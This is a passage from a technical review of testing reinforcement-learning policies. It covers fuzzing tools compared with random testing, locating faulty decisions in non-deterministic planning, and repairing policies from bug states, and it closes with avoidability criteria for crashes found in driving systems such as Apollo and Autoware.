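Mazouni, Gotlieb and two co-authors (2024) examined the original code in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and found errors that affect this comparison. In cooperative navigation, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their start states. In BipedalWalker, about one in five alterations changed nothing. The published code included the version without density guidance only for BipedalWalker, and that version was needlessly slow because it computed the densities and then ignored them.

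After the replicators corrected the errors, the simpler version found more failures than the full one in three of the four original tasks, all except CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They then rewrote the tool from the published description and gave each method 5,000 tests in seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full one in every task, including 175% more in the aircraft task ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Outside CARLA, computing densities more than doubled the total running time. No other settings of the density model made it worth using.

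One reason may be that the model barely ranks the runs. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most densities were either close to zero or practically infinite, as one would expect from a product of hundreds of factors. A threshold then separates these two groups, so small differences in novelty have no effect.

The rest of the guidance, which uses sensitivity and reward, did better. Both versions include it, and both beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was LunarLander, where they found no more failures than random testing did. The policy there failed from only about 0.5% of starts. A test of four million starts showed that these lie close together in parts of the space, which should suit a search that makes small changes to promising states.

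### Searching for different failures

A search guided toward lower rewards may keep finding the same weakness. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for failures that differ in how the policy behaves. They use *quality-diversity search*, an evolutionary method that robotics researchers developed to find many different solutions to one problem.

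Each run of the lander is described by its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. These two numbers define a 50-by-50 grid. One of the two searches, MAP-Elites, keeps the start state with the lowest reward in each cell and alters the kept states to create new tests. It therefore keeps a start that leads to a slightly bad landing in an empty cell, even if it has already found much worse landings in other cells. The other search, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour.

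The table gives the number of failures after 5,000 tests, relative to random testing. The largest reported differences are for the two diversity searches on LunarLander.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | *MDPFuzz* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| LunarLander | +206% | +152% | about equal |
| Taxi, a grid world with one passenger | +12% | −23% | −27% |

Random testing is simple, and in Taxi it beat two of the three guided methods. MAP-Elites was the most consistent. Novelty Search's results varied greatly between repetitions and depended on how the testers described behaviour. In BipedalWalker, it found almost twice as many failures as random testing with one description and about 20% fewer with another.

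The searches increased the variety of failing behaviour only in LunarLander, where MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of failing behaviour than random testing. Even there, the failed landers' final positions were less varied than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the policy touched down in many places but then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Whether this counts as one mistake or many depends on which part of the run the tester describes.

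### A second policy as a witness

The results of these studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in their tasks, budgets and rules for counting failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools and random testing under the same conditions, giving each method five 12-hour sessions on each of three tasks. The tested policies failed on 1.6% of random starts in BipedalWalker, 7.2% in CARLA and 1.1% in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

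Before counting a crash, Kang and colleagues checked whether a second, independently trained policy could succeed from the same input. If it succeeds, the crash was avoidable, which is also how Sievers and colleagues reason when they compare policies. Kang and colleagues used strong policies for this check. These policies failed none of the random tests in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% of those in CARLA.

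The proof is weaker when chance affects the outcome. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that testers can't fully control the randomness in CARLA, because other cars go in random directions at junctions. The second policy may therefore have met easier traffic than the tested policy, so its success doesn't show that the tested policy took a greater risk than necessary.

The check also misses any bug in a state from which both policies fail, even if a third policy would have succeeded. This matters most when the two policies share a weakness, for instance because the simulator rarely produced a certain kind of junction during their training. The check applies only when the tested policy fails, so it also misses slow or wasteful behaviour. In CARLA, 6.6% of random tests ended in a confirmed crash, close to the policy's overall failure rate of 7.2%. The check therefore probably removed few of the crashes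 found by random testing. It may remove more from guided searches, which lead to harder situations.

### When guidance pays

The study compared five tools. For *MDPFuzz*, it used the version revised after the replication. CureFuzz uses a neural network to estimate how unfamiliar a state is, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. G-Model produces unusual situations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. QDFuzz is a quality-diversity search. The table gives the average number of distinct confirmed crashes per session, with the share of tests that produced them in brackets.

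| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| *MDPFuzz* | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |

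Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks, ahead of four purpose-built tools, because it runs tests faster. Guidance usually raises the share of tests that cause a crash but lowers the number of tests completed. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests were three times as likely to cause a crash as random ones, but QDFuzz found fewer crashes in total because it completed only about 132,000 tests, compared with 445,000 for random testing.

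The choice of budget can decide the result. In BipedalWalker, the diversity searches of Mazouni and colleagues clearly beat random testing when each method ran 5,000 tests, but a search of the same kind lost to random testing when each method had 12 hours. A budget set as a number of tests leaves out the extra time that guidance takes.

In CARLA, a single random test took about 18 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second in BipedalWalker. Guiding the search added little to that time, and every method completed roughly 2,000 tests. The number of crashes found therefore depended almost entirely on the share of tests that ended in a crash. MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing, but this result is uncertain because its crash count had a relative standard deviation of 55% over the five sessions. For QDFuzz the figure was 68%, so its lead of 38 crashes over random testing may be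 due to luck.

Guidance is therefore most useful when each test is slow, whether because of the simulator, the policy or the oracle. It still has to steer the search towards failures, and SeqDivFuzz did worse than random testing in CARLA despite running almost as many tests. *FairTest* (2026) summarises work on two tools that benefited from well-chosen guidance. INDAGO, which learns from the situations in which an agent failed during training, found 50% more failures than the best earlier method. PRT, which concentrates on regions where failures are more likely, halved the effort needed to find each failure compared with random testing.

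How soon the crashes appear also matters. MDPFuzz was ahead of the other tools for most of the time in all three tasks. In BipedalWalker, the running total of crashes, averaged over the whole session, was about 4,500 for QDFuzz and 4,000 for random testing, so QDFuzz would have been the better choice for a shorter test. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped long before the 12 hours were over because they discard start states aggressively and ran out of them. CureFuzz reported exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker session, the same as the number of start states it received, so its total probably reflects a built-in limit.

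Kang and colleagues also count the mutations behind each crash. MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one in MountainCar, and G-Model needed nearly 1,000. The count can't include unsuccessful attempts, because only about 1% of the first three tools' tests ended in a crash. It is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it takes to find a crash.

### Does a larger number of crashes make a better policy?

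Developers look for crashes so they can fix the causes. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes from each method, mixing 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 from normal runs and sampling the crash steps ten times as often. They then ran new 12-hour sessions against the retrained policies. The table shows the change in the number of crashes and how many of 1,000 random starts ended in failure. The original policy failed from 16 of those starts.

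| Source of the crashes | Change when the same method tests again | Change under random testing | Failures in 1,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 26 |
| *MDPFuzz* | −19.5% | −10.7% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | 17 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 16 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 19 |

QDFuzz seems to have produced the best repair when QDFuzz also tests the retrained policy, but random testing found 15% more crashes than before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The policy had learned to handle the situations that QDFuzz generates but had become worse in others, which a developer who retests only with QDFuzz would not notice.

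SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes in the sessions before retraining, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. Yet retraining on its crashes produced the only policy that improved against all six methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. The study attributes this to SeqDivFuzz's removal of repetitive cases. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study compares only one retrained policy per method, and CureFuzz, which also aims for variety, produced the worst result under random testing.

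The last column is a rougher measure, since a difference of three failures in 1,000 could easily be chance. It doesn't always agree with the 12-hour random tests, which cover far more situations. After retraining with QDFuzz, the total rose from 16 failures to 19, but retraining had fixed 12 of the old failures and introduced 15 new ones, from starts that the original policy had handled.

Crashes can also help train a *monitor*, a separate program that warns when a run is about to fail. Kang and colleagues trained a network to recognise crashes from 25 steps of a robot's observations and actions. It was 93% to 100% accurate, even when the test crashes came from a different tool, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5.2%. However, the crash examples were the last 25 steps before the fall, while the normal examples came from random points in successful runs. A robot that is already toppling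 is easy to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor could warn in time to prevent the fall.

### What a crash count leaves out

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if either the start state or the path differs. Under this rule, two crashes into the same wall from starting points a centimetre apart count as distinct. A tool that makes small changes to a known crash can therefore raise its crash count quickly without revealing anything new.

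To correct for this, they also sorted the crashes into groups with similar paths. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, 291, but they formed only 2 groups, the fewest of any method. Random testing found 157 crashes in about 6 groups, and G-Model found 188 in about 10. A developer looking for different weaknesses would therefore have learned more from random tests than from MDPFuzz. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz found the most groups, about 16, but random testing found almost as many.

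Varied inputs don't guarantee varied failures. In BipedalWalker, the crashes SeqDivFuzz found came from about 8 groups of start states, more than with any other method, but the robot's movements in those crashes fell into only 2 groups. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the environment to choose promising tests, therefore counts how many groups of behaviour the failures cover, after excluding exact repeats of known failures. It gives every method the same number of simulator runs.

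Using several tools can help, because the start states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between them. Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast tool such as MDPFuzz with one that seeks variety. However, the lack of overlap is only limited evidence that the tools find different mistakes, since a single mistake can cause crashes from thousands of different starts. Kang and colleagues also inspected four BipedalWalker crashes from two groups. The two in one group were forward falls after the robot lost its footing at low speed, and the two in the other were backward falls. Such groups are a better guide to the number of distinct mistakes than a raw crash count, but they sort crashes by how the robot moved, and two similar falls can still begin with different wrong decisions.

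## Which decision was wrong, and does retraining on the bugs help?

To repair a policy, a developer needs to know which decision to change, but after one late mistake, every earlier state in the run can count as a bug. If a car turns a corner, drives along a street for 27 steps and then accelerates into a wall, the state at the corner counts as a bug, even though the policy may have driven perfectly until it accelerated.

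*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) looks for the wrong decision. It calls a state *safe* if some policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from there, and *unsafe* otherwise. A *fault* is a decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. If the car speeds up over several steps, the fault is the step after which it can no longer brake in time, not necessarily the first.

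The word "can" matters because an action may have several possible outcomes, for instance when brakes sometimes fail, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

### A fault in a small example

Imagine a robot that patrols a landing at the top of some stairs:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Door | walk | Hall |
| Hall | walk | Door |
| Hall | run | Door or Edge |
| Edge | step back | Hall or Fallen |

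The policy makes the robot walk from the Door, run in the Hall and step back at the Edge. In one trial, the robot goes from the Door to the Hall, slides to the Edge and falls.

The Edge is unsafe because the only action available there may end in a fall. The Hall is safe because the robot could walk back and forth between the Hall and the Door forever. Running in the Hall is therefore a fault. The Door is also a bug state, since a robot following the policy can fall after starting there. But walking from the Door is not a fault, because it leads only to the Hall.

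Running is a fault even when the robot happens to reach the Door. With luck, the robot may also get back from the Edge to the Hall and run again, so one episode can contain several faults.

### Walking back from the failure

Jain and colleagues first search for an unsafe run. When an action has several possible outcomes, their fuzzer favours the ones that look closest to failure. In one benchmark, a truck must not drive past the end of a road, so the fuzzer can use the remaining distance as a guide.

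They then go through the states of the run from last to first and decide for each one whether a safe policy exists. Later states are closer to the failure, so deciding them is often quick, and the search can reuse the results for earlier states.

Their most effective search, TarjanSafe, follows one sequence of actions until it reaches a verdict, then backs up to try others. On the landing, it works like this:

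1. At the Edge, the only action can lead to a fall, so the search marks the Edge as unsafe.
2. In the Hall, it tries running. One possible outcome is the Edge, so it rejects the action.
3. It then tries walking, which leads to the Door. Walking from the Door leads back to the Hall, which the search is still checking.
4. The search has found a cycle with no unsafe state in it. When it returns to the Hall, where the cycle began, it marks the Hall as safe.

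The search can't mark the Door as safe in step 3 because that verdict depends on the Hall. It uses an algorithm by Robert Tarjan to track groups of states like these, where each state can be reached from the others.

Waiting for the whole group can be very slow. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a task with layers of two states each. Every action can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last state leads back to the start. With 30 layers, the task has only 62 states but more than a billion paths. Every state is safe, but TarjanSafe can't confirm any of them until it returns to the start, so it explores the later layers again for every path.

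Working backwards from all the failure states avoids this problem, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the task. But most tasks have far too many unsafe states for this to be practical. Schmalz and Jain propose iPI, an algorithm that starts with one policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes it only where it finds unsafe states. iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the original benchmarks and scaled far better on a version of Flappy Bird.

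### Would one different decision be enough?

A developer may also want to know how much of the policy's behaviour has to change. Jain and colleagues call a state *r-safe* if some policy can guarantee safety while departing from the tested policy at most $r$ times in any run. In a 1-safe state, changing at most one decision per run is enough to guarantee safety. TarjanSafe checks whether a state is r-safe by tracking how many of the $r$ departures remain. When none remain, the search can only follow the tested policy.

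The landing shows a drawback of counting this way. The robot only needs to walk in the Hall instead of running, but it keeps returning there, and each walk counts as another departure. The Hall is therefore not r-safe for any finite $r$, although the developer has to correct the policy in only one state. If the patrol ended at the Door, the Hall would be 1-safe.

### What the fault search found

Jain and colleagues tested neural-network policies on planning benchmarks and control problems. They allowed up to 30 minutes per state, but almost all checks took a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe without a limit on departures found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. The other runs may have been too hard to analyse or started in states that were already unsafe.

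The restricted searches, with $r$ set to 1 or 2, confirmed far fewer bugs and were no faster on single states. An unrestricted search can often prove safety by finding a short cycle, but a restricted search can't use that cycle if it contains a departure. The restricted searches were sometimes faster on whole runs, where locating a fault also requires proving that the next state is unsafe, and allowing fewer departures leaves fewer alternatives to rule out. That proof is weaker, however, since a policy with more departures might still be safe.

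These checks are much faster than the cost tests on planning benchmarks, which often took hours. One reason is that proving safety doesn't require reaching the goal. On the landing, a cycle of two states is enough to prove safety, however large the rest of the building is. To prove that a route has the lowest cost, a planner would have to rule out every lower-cost route through the building.

The same shortcut can make a fault report misleading. A parked car is safe, so if driving always carries some risk, setting off counts as a fault. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*. They argue that every fault needs fixing only if the user puts safety first wherever it can be guaranteed. In 12 of their 13 benchmark domains, a safe policy exists from every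 start state.

Worst-case reasoning also ignores probabilities. It counts a decision that creates a one-in-a-million risk of a crash as a fault, just like one that makes a crash certain. If the car already faces that risk whatever it does, its state counts as unsafe, so no decision there can be a fault, even driving straight at a wall. Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the probability of failure and counting a decision as a fault if it makes the limit impossible to keep. They leave the necessary analysis to future work.

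### Finding the moment without a planning model

A robot that acts on camera images usually has no written model for such a search. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) instead uses a model that inspects recordings of failed runs. The model checks about one frame per second, plus extra frames where the robot stops, turns or moves its gripper, and then examines suspicious moments more closely. For instance, if the gripper closes and moves away while the object stays on the table, the robot has probably missed its grasp.

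The method then picks the earliest well-supported state at which a useful correction is still possible and starts a repair attempt there. A successful attempt shows that the failure was still avoidable at that point. It doesn't prove which decision was wrong, because the wrong decision may have come later.

Locating the mistake also matters for training. If a robot fails and then recovers, a policy that learns to imitate the whole run would learn both the mistake and the correction. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) therefore keeps only the segments in which a corrective skill succeeded.

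### Training from bug states

A simpler way to use bugs is to start some training episodes from the bug states. Christakis and colleagues tried this on LunarLander in 2022. They tested the policy regularly during training, added the bug states to a pool and drew more and more of the start states from that pool. They trained ten policies this way and ten normally.

Each training run produced many intermediate policies. When the researchers compared the policy with the fewest bugs from each run, guided training did better in eight of the ten pairs and equally well in the other two, averaging 10.9 bugs instead of 16.7. A developer would be more likely to choose the policy with the highest reward. When the researchers compared those policies, guided training gave a higher reward in nine pairs, but it reduced the number of bugs in only seven and increased it in three.

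Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, extended the idea to six environments. Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one easier than the other. Their oracle counted the easier state as a bug if the policy earned less from it than from the harder one in every repetition. They ran these tests after every 2% of training.

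The probability of starting a training run from a bug state was

$$p = \alpha(1-\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and $\alpha$ is a limit, usually set to 0.5. If the reward changes by 20% on average, 40% of the runs start from bug states. When learning becomes unstable, this share falls and the policy trains more from ordinary starts.

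The researchers trained five policies with each method in each environment and compared the number of bugs at similar reward levels:

| Environment | Result of guided training |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | fewer bugs at all reward levels |
| Motorway driving | clearly fewer bugs |
| Dynamic Obstacle, a grid with moving obstacles | slightly fewer bugs |
| Go To Object, a grid-world search task | fewer bugs at the two highest reward levels, mixed below |
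| Driving through an intersection | fewer bugs at some levels, more at another |
| BipedalWalker | fewer bugs at some levels, little difference at others |

Comparing policies with similar rewards is important because a policy that fails everywhere shows few inconsistencies. Guided training also produced somewhat fewer high-reward policies. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard tasks such as BipedalWalker, the policy forgets how to handle ordinary starting states while training on bug states. In tasks with few bugs, it may overfit to those states.

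A bigger problem is that the researchers counted bugs on the same pool of states that supplied the extra start states for training. Only guided training could use those states, so the drop in bugs may partly reflect familiarity with them. Testing on a second pool, kept out of training, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### When a repair causes new failures

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) give the policy examples of what to do instead. They reuse the tests described earlier, at dangerous points in Super Mario Bros., and the many successful runs that fuzzing produces. If the agent fails a test, the tool retrains it on the parts of the successful runs near the point of failure. The tool gradually raises these examples' share of the training data to one half, because a sudden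 change could destroy what the agent already knows.

In Level 4 of the game, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but made the agent less safe overall, because the agent began to fail other tests. A second repair fixed most of these, though one test still failed in three of the five repetitions. Ordinary training for another 15,000 episodes also made the agent less safe, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement after the second repair.

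The result in Level 3 is more worrying for anyone who relies on a fixed set of tests. After one repair, the agent passed almost all of the tests but earned little reward. It kept failing at a point in the level that no test covered. The researchers noticed this from the length of the runs, added examples from that point and repaired the agent again. It was then much safer and earned much more reward than before the first repair.

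They also repaired an agent that had to cross three rooms containing lava. According to the study's text, the share of failed tests fell from 16% to 0.62%. However, the accompanying chart's scale ends at 3%, so 16% may be a misprint for 1.6%. If so, the repair removed about 61% of the failures, not 96%.

Kang and colleagues saw a similar side effect in their retraining experiment, where some repaired policies failed more often under random testing. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) reports the same problem in networks that classify objects. When the repair had to avoid every new error on both the training and the test data, it could fix almost nothing, sometimes only one case or none, and new errors on other data were still possible.

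### Changing as little as possible

Retraining adjusts the whole network, so a correction in one situation can affect decisions in others. Cascioli and colleagues avoid this by using policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends in a leaf with a score for every action. The policy adds the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

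Suppose that in a state where the car should brake, accelerating scores 5 and braking scores 4. Lowering the first score by 0.6 and raising the second by 0.6 puts braking ahead. An optimisation program finds the smallest total change to the leaves that makes the policy choose differently in every known fault state. The change also affects other states that end in the same leaves, so it can correct similar faults that the tests didn't find, but it can also change good decisions.

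The repair only guarantees that the policy takes a different action, which may also be a fault. The researchers therefore test the policy again, add any new faults to the list and repeat the repair with the full list. If the task is finite and a safe policy exists from every start, this procedure would eventually produce a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory. In their experiments on 13 domains, with very few exceptions, it substantially reduced the share of start states from which the policy was unsafe. The policies reached the goal at least as often as before. In some cases a verification program could prove that the final policy was safe.

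*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool that makes even more local changes. It repairs controllers that can be compiled into logic circuits, and leaves every decision outside the chosen regions unchanged. It repaired controllers in three benchmarks, including a docking task and a driving task.

A local change can still cause failures later in the run. If the car now turns before the wall, it enters a street that the old policy never reached, and its unchanged decisions there may be bad. The repaired policy therefore needs a new test from the start of the run, even if only one decision has changed.

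### Adding rules without retraining

The rule-guided method of Tappler and colleagues does not change the network. Their tool, LEGIBLE, finds sets of rules that raise the reward, then adds the sets one at a time and keeps each only if the average reward rises further. The table compares the results with those of policies trained for twice as long.

| Environment | Original reward | Twice the training | With rules |
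|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original level without capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 |
| Motorway driving, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Driving through an intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Rules gave a higher average reward than extra training in all eleven environments. Many of the gains are too large to be luck, but the evidence for individual weaknesses is less certain. In the ordinary motorway task, only 5% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, and the statistical test used a 5% threshold, so some useless rule sets would pass by chance. Randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended ones in three of the five driving environments, so knowledge of symmetries doesn't always help. The measure is average reward, which can rise even if a rule causes a crash in a rare situation.

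### Using tests to choose a policy

Testing can also improve the outcome without repairing any policy. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut and colleagues used testing to choose among 240 policies saved during training. They scored each policy on validation tasks by how many tasks it solved, how many additional test states it solved and how many of those states an oracle confirmed as bugs. They then measured the chosen policy on separate tasks, which avoids the overlap in the experiment with guided start states.

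Choosing the policy by the score, rather than simply by the number of validation tasks solved, reduced the share of confirmed bugs from 66.7% to 47.5% in Miconic, the lift benchmark, and from 30.3% to 21.4% in Transport. It made almost no difference in Blocksworld. In Spanner, it reduced the share from 49.5% to 43.8%, but the chosen policy solved an average of only 73.0 of the 84 test tasks, down from 81.8.

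The researchers also used the scores during training to decide which saved policy to train next. With the full training budget, this raised the number of solved tasks in Childsnack from 35.8 to 47.0 out of 60, but lowered it in Floortile from 23.0 to 18.8. This method can overfit to the validation tasks and abandon policies that would have improved later. Choosing a policy only after training keeps all the candidates available, but it can't produce a policy better than the best of them.

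## What have these tests found in driving systems and robots?

Driving software has to work out what is around the car before deciding what to do. A crash can begin with a pedestrian the software never detected, or with a bad decision about one it did detect, and the two need different tests. A perception test can compare single outputs, because whether a pedestrian is on the road doesn't depend on what the car does next. A decision test has to follow a whole run and determine whether the car could have avoided the crash.

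### Did the software see the obstacle?

An early perception test used Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo receives data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and usually produces more than 100,000 points per frame. The software discards the points outside the area where cars can drive, then looks for obstacles among the rest. In early 2018, testers took recorded frames from real roads and added a few points outside that area, as airborne dust might. Apollo should still have detected all the obstacles on the road.

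| Extra points | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

In one frame, ten extra points were enough to make a pedestrian disappear. The testers told Baidu, which confirmed the error nine days later.

The relation agrees with Baidu's own specification, so each of these frames contains an error. More frames may contain errors, because the testers compared only the number of obstacles. A frame in which one car vanished and a phantom car appeared would have passed. These results don't measure how often Apollo would have crashed, because the testers left out its tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have made up for some of the missed obstacles.

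Later tests covered other sensors and more elaborate relations. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, found that changing the brightness of part of a scene altered which obstacles Apollo's camera software detected. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, check relations in sequences instead of one at a time. Mazouni and colleagues reviewed work up to early 2023 and found that most verification of neural networks still concerned single outputs, such as obstacle detections, rather than sequences of decisions.

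### Would other settings have avoided the crash?

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested a path planner from an industrial partner. The planner gives each possible path a penalty, and a set of weights determines how much hard acceleration or a dangerous situation adds to it. Calò and colleagues call a collision avoidable if the same planner, with different weights, gets through the same scenario safely. Those weights are evidence that the planner could have done better, and producing them requires no expert knowledge of driving.

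The study compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. The sequential search, which followed industrial practice, first found a collision and then looked for weights that would avoid it. The combined search looked for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential search found none. A search aimed only at causing a crash can find one so severe that no weights would prevent it, much as the biased walks in Floortile tended to reach unsolvable states.

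This definition misses some bugs. If the planner's logic is wrong, or the car never detected the obstacle, changing the weights may not help, even though a better driver would have avoided the collision. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, and add that the definition only works for planners built this way.

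Another problem is that the right weights may be clear only in hindsight. Suppose one set of weights avoids a crash with a car that brakes suddenly, and another avoids a crash with a car that swerves. If the two situations look the same until it's too late, no planner could know which weights to use. A 2020 poster from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) describes a partial solution by the same group, which is to search for a single set of weights that avoids several collisions and stays close to the original. According to the poster, no configuration is best everywhere.

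*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also looks for avoidable failures, in simulated traffic with varied drivers. It presents avoidability as more flexible than a hard-coded rule for deciding when the planner is to blame.

In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) made obstacles suddenly appear and disappear in front of a simulated car running Apollo. Many of the resulting crashes don't reveal a bug, since no car can stop for a wall that appears a metre ahead. Han and Zhou therefore used metamorphic relations to pick out the genuine failures. For example, a relation could say that a car that stops for a wall 30 metres away should also stop for one 40 metres away. A crash at 40 metres would then deserve attention. Han and Zhou report a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the failures that the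 two submitted. The simulation was deliberately unrealistic, so this rate doesn't estimate how often Apollo fails in traffic.

### Comparison with a careful driver

Tran and colleagues judge avoidability by a standard that doesn't depend on the tested software. They use a model of a careful human driver from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. In one of their scenarios, an oncoming car makes a U-turn into the tested car's side of the road. The model driver responds as follows:

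1. The driver notices the danger when a corner of the other car crosses into that side of the road.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

At 40 km/h, the car travels almost 13 metres before it begins to brake. If the model driver still avoids the collision, the scenario counts as avoidable. With the car at 20 km/h and an oncoming car at 10 km/h, the model driver crashes if the U-turn begins 15 metres away but avoids the collision at 16 metres.

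The researchers then tested scenarios just on the avoidable side of this boundary. They ran Autoware, an open-source system that some commercial taxis and buses use, in the AWSIM-Labs simulator. They also ran six neural-network driving agents in CARLA, the simulator from the earlier fuzzing experiments. They ran each scenario three times, and 176 of the 426 runs ended in a collision.

The systems failed in very different situations, which the totals don't show. When the tested car was one lane away from the centre of the road, an agent called LAV hit the turning car in all six runs. In the other scenario, where an oncoming car briefly swerves around an obstacle, LAV avoided the car in all 18 runs, while the other five agents crashed every time. Autoware had no U-turn collisions in the lane nearest the centre, but in the next lane it crashed in 9 of 30 runs at 20 to 40 km/h, all with the slower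 oncoming car.

Adding an emergency brake that acts when a collision is less than two seconds away removed all nine of those crashes and left only three collisions in the swerve scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the driver model alone, because that model represents the car as a rectangle on a flat plane, while the car with the brake succeeded in the same simulator where the original car crashed.

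In every scenario, at least one system also had a run without a collision. However, a safe run by Autoware in AWSIM-Labs doesn't prove that an agent in CARLA could have been safe, since the two simulators may move the cars differently. A verdict of "unavoidable" is even weaker evidence, because the model driver only brakes, and another driver might have steered around the danger.

### What share of the crashes were avoidable?

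What these tests find depends on how the tester produces the crashes and what standard the driver has to meet. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) starts from an existing drive, perturbs it until a crash becomes more likely, and then looks for safe paths. An ideal system acting about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of the resulting accidents. That standard is demanding, and some of those accidents might have been unavoidable for any real driver.

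Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, had one language model write dangerous traffic scenarios for CARLA, while a second gave it new directions whenever progress stalled. They ran up to 450 scenarios in each session, with ten sessions per setup, and about 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision. To judge these, they look at the last two seconds before impact. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than

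$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ metres},$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second, this comes to about 19 metres.

By this rule, 60% of the collisions were avoidable on average. The share was 40% or 80%, depending on which of two speed policies the setup used for the tested car.

The rule can also be wrong about individual crashes. The formula gives 1.5 metres for a stationary car, so if another driver hits that car from behind, the stationary car is at fault under the rule whenever the road ahead of it is clear. The rule also doesn't account for a car that cuts in too late for braking to help. Ghazal and colleagues call the label weak evidence that a crash reveals a weakness engineers can fix, which seems right.

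Other recent searches aim to find a variety of failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*From Conflicts to Collisions*, 2026) first look for traffic conflicts and then alter them until they become collisions. They found up to 12 types of collision in a single run on Apollo, twice as many as earlier methods found. That gives developers more to examine, but the count doesn't show how many of these types Apollo could have prevented.

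### When a quieter road is more dangerous

Comparing an easier scene with a harder one would avoid needing a model driver. But removing a car is sure to make the task easier only if the other drivers don't react, as in the Highway game.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested car is 15 metres from a junction and moving at 15 metres per second. Another car in the lane beside it is moving at the same speed and is 5 metres from the junction. An oncoming driver is waiting to turn across both lanes and needs one second to reach the tested car's lane.

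When both cars are present, the oncoming driver waits about 0.7 seconds for the nearer one to pass, then turns. The turning car enters the tested car's lane after 1.7 seconds, and by then the tested car has gone through.

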